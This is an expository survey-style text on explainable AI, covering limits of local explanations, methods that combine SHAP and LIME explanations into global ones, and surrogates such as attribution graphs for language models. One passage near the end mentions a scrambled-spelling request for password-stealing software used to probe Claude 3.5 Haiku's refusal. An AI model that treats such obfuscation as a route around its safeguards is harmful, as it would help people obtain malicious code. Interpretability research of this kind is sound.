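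*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a more recent theorem about what carries over from one trained model to another. When two features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely mainly on either one, so a ranking of features that is faithful to each model has to change from model to model. A ranking therefore can't be faithful to each model, stable across the models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. The contradiction takes four lines to derive, and a computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

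### Trained networks are not arbitrary functions

The proofs rely on strange functions, such as one that matches f within 0.001 of x and does something unrelated elsewhere. Training on real data is unlikely to produce such functions, so the reader may have far fewer possibilities to consider than all differentiable functions.

Bilodeau and colleagues offer some evidence against this objection. They tested attribution methods on networks trained on eight datasets, and the methods their theorem covers often did little better than guessing. The failure therefore doesn't seem to require functions like g, at least on these tasks.

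This evidence bears less directly on gradients, which fail when the network bends sharply near x. If trained networks are smooth, a gradient carries information about nearby inputs. But the reader has to know how smooth the network is before drawing any conclusion from the gradient, and the gradient at x doesn't show this. Günther and colleagues therefore require an assurance from the developer. That seems too strict for an engineer who has tested many similar networks and has good reason to expect a moderate β. It is more reasonable for a loan applicant, who has no such experience and may not trust the bank.

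### Many explanations at once

Günther and colleagues judge each explanation on its own and state that if each of m explanations is uninformative, all m together are too. This is true for gradients over all differentiable functions, because one can alter the function in a tiny ball around each of the m inputs.

A local explanation that is uninformative on its own can be informative in combination with others, if the class of models has enough structure to connect them. Suppose that for every model in the class, the output at some distant input is positive if the slopes at two particular inputs have the same sign, and negative otherwise. Knowing both slopes determines the sign of the distant output, but knowing only one leaves it open.

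Neural networks of a known form have a great deal of structure. Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, proved that someone can recover a network with one hidden layer of h ReLU units exactly from about h·log h gradients and outputs, whatever the number of features. Their method follows a random line through the input space and uses binary search to find where the gradient changes. Each change occurs where one unit switches on or off. For example, take

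f = max(x₁, 0) + 3·max(x₂, 0)

The gradient is (1, 3) when both inputs are positive and (1, 0) when x₂ is negative. The difference, (0, 3), is the second unit's contribution. After finding all h contributions this way, the method uses further outputs to work out their signs.

The theorem requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so there can't be more units than features. The person also has to know the form of the network, choose the inputs and receive exact gradients. Applicants who compare their explanations can do none of this. In experiments on two image datasets, however, Milli and colleagues fitted new models to the gradients of trained ones and needed far fewer queries than with predictions alone. This worked even when they didn't know the type of model.

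Many local explanations together can determine the whole model, but the result is a copy of the network, which is as hard to understand as the original. An auditor who pools explanations, as Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose, has a more modest aim. The auditor also has more information, because each explanation comes with a region in which it is supposed to hold.

### Whether complexity is the right measure

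Rademacher complexity can miss information that most people would want. Suppose a rule has a precision of 0.99 and covers a tenth of a bank's applicants. Anyone who knows the rule can correctly predict the decision for 99% of the applicants it covers. But when the possible models are deep trees, the definition based on Rademacher complexity counts the rule as uninformative, because for any list of applicants and any pattern of decisions, some tree fits the pattern and keeps the precision at 0.99.

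The definition has a similar problem with SHAP. Subtracting the sum of the SHAP values from the prediction gives the model's average output, which depends on all inputs and can't be worked out from the prediction alone. But a deep tree can fit any n points and still have that average, so under the definition, learning the average doesn't count as ruling anything out about the rest of the model.

The definition measures only what a reader can rule out, so it is a good test for claims that allow no exceptions, such as that the model never refuses anyone with a certain profile. An explanation that is "uninformative" by this definition may still be good evidence of what to expect for most applicants.

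Günther and colleagues argue that a local explanation and the model's behaviour at other inputs must constrain each other, because the algorithms that produce the explanation probe the model at those inputs. This is their reply to another objection, that a local explanation only has to account for one decision, so it shouldn't matter how little it reveals about the others. They also argue that no presentation can supply information the explanation lacks, so an explanation must be informative to be useful, though being informative is not enough.

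That last step holds only if "useful" means useful for learning about the model. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) instead measures an explanation's value by how much it improves a decision, such as whether to order a biopsy. The paper proves that an ideal decision-maker who already has the patient's data gains nothing from an explanation, because the explanation is computed from those data and the prediction. People may still gain, since they don't use all the information in the data.

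Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found no significant improvement in decisions from them. In Guo and colleagues' own analysis of chest X-rays, LIME and SHAP explanations carried less information about the right decision than a similar case did. A highlighted patch could still lead a radiologist to a tumour they had overlooked, but they would not learn from it how the model will treat the next X-ray.

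## Combining local explanations into a global one

One explanation may reveal little about a complex model, but software can produce one for every row of a dataset. Researchers have proposed turning these explanations into an account of the whole model by averaging them, selecting a few, or merging similar ones.

### The case for starting locally

The best-known argument for combining local explanations comes from Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, in *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (2020). They argue that an explanation of one prediction is more faithful to the model than a global approximation, because it has much less to account for. Someone who combines many of these explanations can then see general patterns without losing the accuracy of each one.

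A simulation showed how a simple global model can mislead. The simulated outcome depended only on age and body mass index, but when the true relationship was even moderately curved, a linear model fitted to the data put weight on irrelevant features.

Explaining a whole dataset with SHAP used to be slow. The TreeExplainer paper estimates that sampling-based methods would have needed years of processor time to reproduce its results on even the smallest of its three medical datasets. TreeExplainer works only on models built from decision trees. It replaces the sum over all sets of features with a calculation for each leaf of each tree, which gives exact SHAP values in a reasonable time.

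One model, trained on 14,407 people and 79 features, predicted the risk of death over twenty years. In a summary plot of this model, each feature has a row, and each person is a dot placed according to that feature's SHAP value. Many medical tests had a long tail of dots to the right, because they mattered little on average but greatly raised the predicted risk for a few people. No similar tails stretched to the left, so abnormal results rarely lowered the predicted risk by much.

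Ranking features by average importance can hide large effects that occur in only a few people. Suppose an abnormal test result adds 1 to the risk score of one person in 100 and nothing to anyone else's. The test result's mean absolute SHAP value is about 0.02, the same as that of a feature that moves everyone's score up or down by 0.02.

Lundberg and colleagues also plotted each person's SHAP value for blood pressure against their blood pressure. People with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values, largely because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more at younger ages. To separate such effects, they introduced SHAP interaction values, which assign part of the prediction to each pair of features. Using these values, they found that the gap in predicted risk between men and women was widest at age 60.

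In the most convincing demonstration, Lundberg and colleagues introduced an error on purpose to see whether it could be detected. They trained a model to predict the length of hospital stays, simulated three years of use, and swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but it was clear in a plot of how much the room 6 feature contributed to that error. The same kind of plot also revealed a real, previously unnoticed fault in the hospital's electronic records.

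The other findings are harder to check. A plot of SHAP values doesn't predict the model's output for a new person, so it has no fidelity score. The reader has to spot the pattern and then test it on the model.

### What averaging loses

Many users reduce the plots to a single number per feature. For example, *Development and validation of an explainable XGBoost model for early mortality prediction*, a study of children with sepsis, ranks features by mean absolute SHAP value to describe the model's overall behaviour.

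For f = x₁·x₂ on the square, the surrogate at (a, b) has slopes b and a, and both SHAP values are ab/2. All of these average to zero, because positive and negative values cancel. Taking absolute values first prevents the cancellation and gives each feature a mean absolute SHAP value of

½ · E|a| · E|b| = ½ · ½ · ½ = 1/8

The two features are therefore equally important, but the number doesn't show what they do. Compare f with a function in which the inputs don't interact at all:

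h = (|x₁| + |x₂| − 1) / 2

| Summary over the square | f | h |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | 0 |
| Average slope, each feature | 0 | 0 |
| Average absolute slope, each feature | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average SHAP value, each feature | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value, each feature | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Variance explained by the best linear fit | 0% | 0% |

These averages don't show that the inputs multiply in f and add in h, but the individual explanations differ between the two functions. When x₁ is 0.8, its SHAP value under h is always 0.15, while under f it ranges from −0.4 to 0.4 depending on x₂. A plot like the one for blood pressure would show this difference, and SHAP interaction values would assign all of f's output to the pair x₁ and x₂.

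### Whether a feature with no importance can be dropped

Researchers also use mean absolute SHAP values to discard features that seem not to matter. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can matter even when its SHAP value is exactly zero at every real input. They consider the common version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from their overall distribution.

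Their counterexample is a function on a ring, which they found by computer. A smaller one shows the same problem. Suppose the data consist of four equally common points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the model is

f = x₁ · (1 − 4x₂²)

At all four points, f equals x₁. At the corners of the square, such as (1, 1), f equals −3x₁, but no real input lies there.

SHAP nevertheless uses the corners. At (1, 0), someone who knows only that x₁ = 1 expects an output of −1, the average of two equally likely outputs, 1 and −3. Someone who knows only that x₂ = 0 expects 0, and the true output is 1. Revealing x₁ first therefore changes the expected output from 0 to −1, and revealing it second changes it from 0 to 1. The SHAP value of x₁ is the average of these two changes, which is zero. The same holds at the other three points, so x₁ has a mean absolute SHAP value of zero even though it alone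 determines every real prediction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero at every combination of the features' observed values, including combinations absent from the data, the model doesn't depend on that feature on those combinations. In practice, it is enough to shuffle each column of the data independently before running SHAP. In the four-point example, a quarter of the shuffled inputs are corners, where the SHAP value of x₁ is 2 or −2, so the mean absolute SHAP value of x₁ rises from 0 to 0.5.

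They also cover values that are small but not zero. If a model with d features has outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with

mean squared error < d² · ε

A similar bound holds for Kernel SHAP, whether or not its estimates are close to the true SHAP values.

This bound adds nothing unless ε is below 1/(4d²), because even a constant can match such a model with a mean squared error of at most 1/4. That threshold is 0.0025 for ten features and about 0.00004 for the 79 features of the mortality model. The error is also averaged over shuffled data, so it could be larger on real data if they occupy only a small part of the shuffled range. People already use SHAP to remove features, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues want to make that practice sound. They don't recommend SHAP as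 a first choice for it.

### Picking representative cases

Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure for choosing which LIME explanations to show, called submodular pick, keeps the explanations whole. It first gives each feature j a global importance, where W_ij is its weight in explanation i:

I_j = √( Σ_i |W_ij| )

The procedure then looks for a small set of explanations that together cover as many important features as possible. Finding the best set is intractable, so it starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation whose not-yet-covered features have the highest total importance. Users who saw explanations chosen this way made better choices between models and between features than users who saw randomly chosen ones.

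The procedure selects explanations to cover the features, not the inputs. For x₁·x₂, almost every surrogate has non-zero weights on both features, so the first explanation covers both and a second adds no coverage. If the first came from (0.8, 0.5), a reader would conclude that raising x₁ increases the output, which is false in the half of the square where x₂ is negative.

The importance score also has problems, which *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) examines for text. The score favours common words because it adds up weights over all documents. For example, "the" with a weight of 0.01 in 900 documents scores √9 = 3, while "goalkeeper" with a weight of 0.5 in eight documents scores √4 = 2.

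The global importance scores were tested on two neural networks, one that judged whether a sentence was positive or negative and one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics. The test removed words from each document in order of global importance and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Removing words by LIME's importance score lowered the probability only slightly more than removing random words, and the first few words removed had no more effect than random ones.

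Averaging each word's weight over the documents in which it appears worked much better, as did lowering a word's score when its weight is spread over many classes. The average did slightly better on sentiment, and the class-based version did better on the 20 topics. That is reasonable, because "goalkeeper" may matter a great deal for posts about hockey and not at all elsewhere, which lowers its average.

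These results come from only two models, but they show that the same local explanations can give a good or a nearly useless global ranking, depending on the formula that combines them. Even the better rankings only identify influential words and don't predict what the model will do with a new document.

### Merging explanations step by step

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020), arrange explanations in a tree. Each leaf is the explanation of one input, the root is one explanation for the whole dataset, and the levels between them explain groups. Their method, MAME, finds the weights θ_i for all inputs together by minimising

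Σ_i [ Σ_z ψ(x_i, z) · (f(z) − θ_i·z)² + α_i · ‖θ_i‖₁ ] + β · Σ_{i<j} w_ij · ‖θ_i − θ_j‖

The first term is LIME's weighted error over points z near x_i, and the second keeps each explanation short. The last term penalises differences between the explanations of linked inputs. When β is zero, every input has its own LIME explanation. As β grows, linked explanations move closer together and merge, until only one is left.

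In tests on five datasets, MAME's explanations tracked changes in the output better than those chosen by submodular pick. MAME's error was 11% lower for random forests and 34% lower for neural networks. These figures are averages over all levels of the tree, so they don't measure the accuracy of any one level.

In a user study of a single level, thirty data scientists each saw four group explanations of a loan model, produced by MAME, by submodular pick or by a method that clustered finished LIME explanations. They then matched ten new applicants to the groups and guessed the model's predicted probability of repayment for each. Those who used MAME matched 7.5 applicants correctly on average, compared with 2.9 for submodular pick and 0.7 for clustering. Random matching would give 2.5. The MAME users' guesses had a mean squared error of 0.033, or a typical miss of about 18 percentage points.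 Those who used the other two methods typically missed by about 33 points.

How the explanations merge depends on which inputs the user links. In these experiments, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues linked inputs whose predictions were adjacent when sorted by size, assuming that similar predictions have similar explanations. This assumption fails for x₁·x₂. The inputs (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.5) have the same prediction but opposite slopes, so merging their explanations would cancel the slopes out.

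Other methods merge rules instead of weights. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) argued that building up from local rules was more promising than training one simple model to imitate the whole. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) puts this idea into practice. It starts with rules that each explain one decision, such as "refuse anyone aged 25 or under who earns at most 900", and repeatedly merges them into more general rules. If several final rules apply to a new case, it uses the most accurate one. Setzu and colleagues report that the resulting small rule sets imitated several models about as well as the best methods that build a global explanation directly.

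*CFIRE* (2025) builds rules from feature attributions. It finds sets of features that local explanations often mark as important together, and writes rules that use only those features. Equally accurate models can rely on different features, so the paper tested the method on 50 accurate models for each task and found that it performed consistently well.

### Splitting the data where effects differ

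The methods above start from explanations and try to group them. *GLEAMS* (Visani, Stanzione and Garreau, 2024) instead divides the input space into boxes and fits one linear surrogate in each. It runs the model on points spread evenly over the space and fits a linear function to the outputs. If the fit is poor, it splits the space in two and repeats the process in each half. It stops splitting a box when the surrogate explains 95% of the variance there or too few points are left in it.

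To choose a split, GLEAMS sorts the points by one feature and adds up, point by point, how each one would change the fitted coefficients. It splits where this running total is furthest from zero. For x₁·x₂, the first fit is flat. Every point with a negative x₁ pulls the slope for x₂ down, and every point with a positive x₁ pulls it up, so the running total is largest in size at x₁ = 0. Splitting there gives

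- f ≈ 0.5·x₂ when x₁ is positive
- f ≈ −0.5·x₂ when x₁ is negative.

One split raises the explained variance from 0% to 75%. It also shows that the effect of x₂ changes direction with the sign of x₁, which no average could show.

Even here, averaging loses information. GLEAMS measures a feature's global importance by its average absolute slope, with each box weighted by its volume. After this first split, x₂ has an importance of 0.5 and x₁ has none, although x₁ determines which formula applies. (GLEAMS would continue splitting, since 75% is below its threshold.)

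On simple test functions made of linear pieces in rectangular regions, GLEAMS recovered the functions almost perfectly. On real data, Visani and colleagues checked whether each method's attributions ranked features by how much the output changed when that feature varied over its full range. For neural networks, the rank correlations were:

| Dataset | LIME | SHAP | GLEAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
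| House prices | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Parkinson's symptoms | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The GLEAMS paper attributes the poor results on the last two datasets to their larger number of features, and predicts that running the model on more points would help. But the number of boxes needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, so more points may not be enough. GLEAMS also spreads its points evenly over the whole input space, so many of its boxes cover inputs that never occur.

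Lundberg and colleagues instead grouped the data by clustering people with similar SHAP values. In the mortality model, this produced recognisable groups, such as people with early-onset high blood pressure. Members of a group have similar scores for similar reasons, but the same change may affect their scores differently. For x₁·x₂, the clustering would put (0.8, 0.5) and (−0.8, −0.5) together, although raising x₁ increases the output at the first point and decreases it at the second.

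### Replacing hundreds of surrogates with five

ExplainReduce, the method by Seppäläinen and colleagues that selects a small set of surrogates, works with any local explanation that can make predictions. It builds the set one surrogate at a time, always adding the one that improves the set most. The user can choose to improve coverage, average error or a mixture of the two:

U(S) = λ · C(S) + (1 − λ) · (share of the initial error removed)

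where C(S) is the share of inputs that the set covers, and λ is usually 0.5. Adding surrogates this way always achieves at least 63% of the best possible score for a set of that size. In practice it does better. With five of 100 LIME surrogates on each of four datasets, the sets built for coverage covered between 78% and 86% of the inputs on average, and the best possible sets covered between 80% and 87%.

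About five surrogates matched all 500 on new inputs for most of the twelve datasets tested, which had between 2,059 and 266,421 rows. Using more than five brought little improvement.

A random forest was trained to distinguish quark jets from gluon jets in simulated particle collisions. Five LIME surrogates had an average error of about 0.02 on new jets, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate analysis of the same data, four surrogates were enough to reproduce patterns that physicists expect, such as that wider jets are more likely to come from gluons than from quarks.

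In a stricter test on synthetic data, Seppäläinen and colleagues generated four clusters of points, each with its own linear rule. The method recovered four surrogates close to the true rules and assigned most new points to the right one.

Across the datasets, ExplainReduce was at least as accurate as submodular pick and about as accurate as GLocalX. GLocalX was slightly more accurate on one dataset, but it took hundreds or thousands of seconds, while ExplainReduce took a few.

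However, five surrogates can do as well as 500 and still describe the model poorly. This could happen on the Adult census data, where a single linear model did better on new people than all the local surrogates. Users therefore have to measure how well the selected surrogates describe the model on each dataset.

### What a combined explanation needs

For x₁·x₂, it is possible to work out exactly how much a few surrogates achieve. Take the four tangent planes at (±0.5, ±0.5), one in the middle of each quadrant, and compare different ways of using them with simpler descriptions:

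| Description of the model | How the reader chooses a surrogate | Error as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| One linear model | no choice needed | 100% |
| Two linear models | sign of x₁ | 25% |
| Four tangent planes | signs of x₁ and x₂ | 6% |
| The same four tangent planes | at random | 306% |

Four surrogates describe the model well with the right rule, but are three times worse than always predicting the average without it. A collection of surrogates is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it includes such a rule.

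The methods differ in the rule they use to decide which surrogate applies to a new input. MAME and ExplainReduce use the surrogate of the nearest training input. A computer can apply this rule, but a person would have to search the data, and the rule doesn't describe in general where each surrogate holds. The boxes of GLEAMS and the conditions of GLocalX are rules that a person can read if there are few of them. Averaged attributions have no such rule, since they don't predict anything.

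A set of local surrogates is a global explanation when it is small enough to read, has a usable rule for choosing which one to use for a given input, and has low error on new inputs when the reader follows that rule. This error should be compared with that of a single linear model, because a set that is no more accurate only adds complexity.

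## Surrogates fitted to single prompts in language models

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction in terms of the input. Researchers who study language models also want to know what happens between input and output, so they fit surrogates to a model's internal steps on a single prompt. These surrogates can reproduce the model exactly on that prompt, but an exact match is little evidence that they describe the model well.

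### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, each embedding has 3,072 numbers. Every layer then adds its output to a running total for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's total into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

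Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part moves information between positions. Each of its several attention heads scores the available positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and copies information from the positions in proportion to those weights. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Before each part, the model normalises the residual stream by dividing it by a measure of its size.

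A transformer is nonlinear in three places: the attention weights, the MLPs and the normalisation. Fixing the nonlinear terms at the values they take on one prompt leaves only additions and multiplications by constants, so the whole model becomes a linear map.

### One linear map per prompt

Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, carries this out for six families of open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Write x* for the embeddings of the prompt being explained. Golden replaces the normalisation x/√var(x) with x/√var(x*), whose denominator is a constant, and freezes the attention weights in the same way. The MLPs in these models use functions such as Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), which are products of x and a nonlinear term, so Golden freezes the nonlinear term and keeps x. The model's output is then

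y* = Σ J_i(x*) · x_i*

with one matrix J_i for each token. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and this one is "detached" because the software treats the frozen terms as constants when it differentiates.

The reconstruction is almost perfect, with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ for 32-bit numbers and 10⁻³ for 16-bit numbers. This error is probably due to rounding. The ordinary Jacobian, which includes the derivatives of the nonlinear terms, doesn't reproduce the output.

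But this accuracy holds only at x*. For example, freezing the sigmoid in Swish at x = 1 gives the surrogate 0.73x, which matches Swish's value of 0.73 there. At x = 2, the surrogate gives 1.46, but the true value is 1.76. The surrogate's slope is wrong even at x = 1, where it is 0.73 instead of 0.93, because the surrogate ignores how the sigmoid changes with x.

The model f = x₁·x₂ has the same problem. Freezing x₂ at 0.5 gives the surrogate 0.5x₁, and freezing x₁ at 0.8 gives 0.8x₂. Both are exact at (0.8, 0.5), but the first depends only on x₁ and the second only on x₂, so they give conflicting explanations of the same output. The MLPs in Llama also multiply two functions of the input, and Golden has to choose which one to freeze.

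Golden acknowledges that the matrices would be very different a short distance from the input, but argues that this matters less for language models, because their inputs are discrete tokens and nobody needs to explore the space between them. That is a fair reply about tiny changes, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know how the model handles a differently worded prompt, which needs a new set of matrices.

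The matrices are also hard to read. In Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million, so the eight matrices for an eight-token prompt have about 75 million. Golden finds that a few directions account for most of each matrix and translates those directions into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the words include "bridge", "highway" and "Golden".

In a pilot test, Golden also applied a matrix computed from one prompt, "The Golden Gate", to another, "Here is a painting of the". Qwen 3 8B normally continued the second prompt with "same scene as in the previous question", but with the matrix mixed in, it wrote about a painting of the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix evidently carries a concept that works outside its original prompt, but it changed the model's answer to the second prompt rather than predicting it.

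### Replacing the MLPs with features

Circuit tracing, a method from the AI company Anthropic, describes a model's computation in units that people can often name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) starts from transcoders, which are networks trained to predict an MLP's output from its input through many "features", only a few of which are active on any token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly, such as those about a particular sport.

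In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ · x^ℓ)

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The reconstructed MLP output at layer ℓ adds up the contributions of features from all layers up to ℓ:

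ŷ^ℓ = Σ over ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) · a^ℓ′

Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ^ℓ and the true output y^ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

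Replacing all the MLPs with these reconstructions gives the replacement model, a global surrogate that can run on any prompt. For the 18-layer model, the surrogate's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a diverse set of prompts. The test was hard because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a 98.7% match for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts about storing and retrieving memories. The models, transcoders and prompts all differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress since 2025.

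The replacement model matches the original poorly on varied text partly because errors build up across layers. Each layer's features were trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model they receive activations that contain errors from earlier layers.

### Where the exact match comes from

To study one prompt p, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on p and freeze its attention weights and normalisation denominators. At every layer and position, they also compute what the transcoder missed,

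e^ℓ = y^ℓ(p) − ŷ^ℓ(p)

and add it back as a constant. Each MLP output is now ŷ^ℓ + e^ℓ, which equals y^ℓ by construction, so every activation and logit matches the original exactly.

The error terms guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is, because they "absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture" (the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). Even a transcoder with no active features would match, because ŷ^ℓ would be zero and e^ℓ would be the entire output.

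A correction of this kind can make any surrogate exact at a single input. Suppose the surrogate for x₁·x₂ is g = x₁. At (0.8, 0.5), g gives 0.8 when the true value is 0.4, so the error term is −0.4 and the corrected surrogate is x₁ − 0.4. This gives the right value at that input, but its slopes there are 1 and 0 when the true slopes are 0.5 and 0.8. At (−0.8, −0.5), it gives −1.2 when the true value is 0.4.

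The exact match is therefore only agreement on a single prompt. Whether the local replacement model explains anything depends on how much of the computation runs through the features rather than the error terms.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph displays the local replacement model's computation on its prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from a source s to a feature or output t is

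A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the weight of all the linear paths between them. The edges into a feature add up to the feature's input before the threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already shown that transcoders and frozen attention make such graphs exactly linear for a given input.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features that promote the first letter of each word, and these feed into features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has hardly any influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention weights, which are fixed in the graph.

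Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so they prune the graph. They take the absolute size of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix A. Influence along paths of any length is then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers the two-step paths, A³ the three-step paths, and so on. Keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output typically removes nine nodes in ten and all but one in 500 edges.

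Two scores measure how much the error terms contribute:

- Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features and not from error terms, with influential nodes counting for more.
- The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that someone can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens without ending at an error term.

One representative graph, for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" and the completion "telephone", had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The replacement score is lower because losses compound along a path. If 80% of the input at every step comes from tokens and features, 64% of the influence is left after two steps and 51% after three.

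Single-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37 on the same prompt. Their paths are longer because a concept that persists through several layers requires a new feature in each one. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 3.7 steps with single-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

These scores have since improved modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four transcoder designs on 100 prompts. The best design, which shares one budget of active features across layers, beat a version with a separate budget for each layer by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness.

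A graph can also fail completely on a prompt that the local replacement model reproduces exactly. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

### Mechanistic faithfulness

A surrogate can reproduce all of the original model's activations but compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ask whether the local replacement model and the original respond alike to changes in their internal activations, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that comparing outputs can't distinguish two mechanisms that always produce the same output. Changing internal activations partly addresses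 this objection, because it can distinguish mechanisms that ordinary prompts don't.

In one test, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. These effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. This is a good result, but it somewhat overstates how well the graphs match the model, because the test also held the attention weights fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another then follows almost automatically from the weights used to build the graph, so only the indirect effects through other features really test the graphs.

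Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, separated the two kinds of effect. They studied why Qwen-3 models continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". In the graphs, features for "accountant" were already active and promoted "an" partly through intermediate features. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fivefold made it more likely in cases where a model had got it wrong. When they froze all other features, the effects were much weaker, which suggests that the intermediate features matter.

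In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the whole local replacement model with the original by making the same change to both and measuring the resulting changes in later layers. One layer later, these had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer. The directions of the changes diverged gradually, but their sizes could become very inaccurate, possibly because the local replacement model's frozen normalisation no longer rescales them.

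Larger transcoders reproduced the original model's next token more often but were less mechanistically faithful, doing slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

The successful interventions in individual case studies are weaker evidence than they look. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the output, and they usually reported the layer range with the largest effect. Such experiments can confirm that a group of features pushes the output in a certain direction, but not that the graph gives the right strength of that effect.

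Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* how a surrogate can match a model's outputs by the wrong means. They trained transcoders for a four-layer model to reproduce its final output. In one condition, every transcoder received the original model's activations. In the other, each received activations that included the errors of earlier transcoders. Accurate copies of the MLPs would do about equally well in both conditions.

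The transcoders did well only in the condition they were trained in. Those trained on the original activations raised the model's prediction loss by as little as 0.18 on those activations, but by around 3 when their inputs contained errors from other transcoders. Those trained with such errors had learned to compensate for them, and raised the loss by as little as 0.32 when the errors were present, but by 1.6 to 2.2 on the original activations.

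Circuit tracing avoids the worst of this by training its transcoders to match each layer's activations and not just the final output. But training each layer separately doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same experiments, transcoders trained one at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when each was used alone, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together.

### Explaining attention

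A surrogate that freezes attention weights doesn't explain why the model attended to particular words, which is the most interesting step in many prompts. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". According to the attribution graph, it does so because "Sally" appeared earlier, but the graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

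Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in much of this gap. Before the conversion to weights, an attention score is a product of the activations at two positions, the one looking (the query) and the one looked at (the key). If the activations are sums of features, with activations a_i and b_j and directions u_i and v_j, the score is, apart from bias and error terms,

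Σ over i, j of a_i · b_j · (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j)

Each term measures how much one pair of features contributed. For "Aunt Sally", an important pair linked features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers removed these features from "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead.

They also asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The original graph traced the answer "B" only to the letter B in the question. The new method showed that attention heads attended to option B because of features that mark a correct answer. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice.

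The extension may make the graphs even more specific to their prompt. To find out which heads carried each edge, Kamath and colleagues used features that describe the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. They chose these features because the alternatives, which also replace the attention layers, accumulated too much error. The method also explains each position's attention score separately, although the final attention weights depend on competition between positions.

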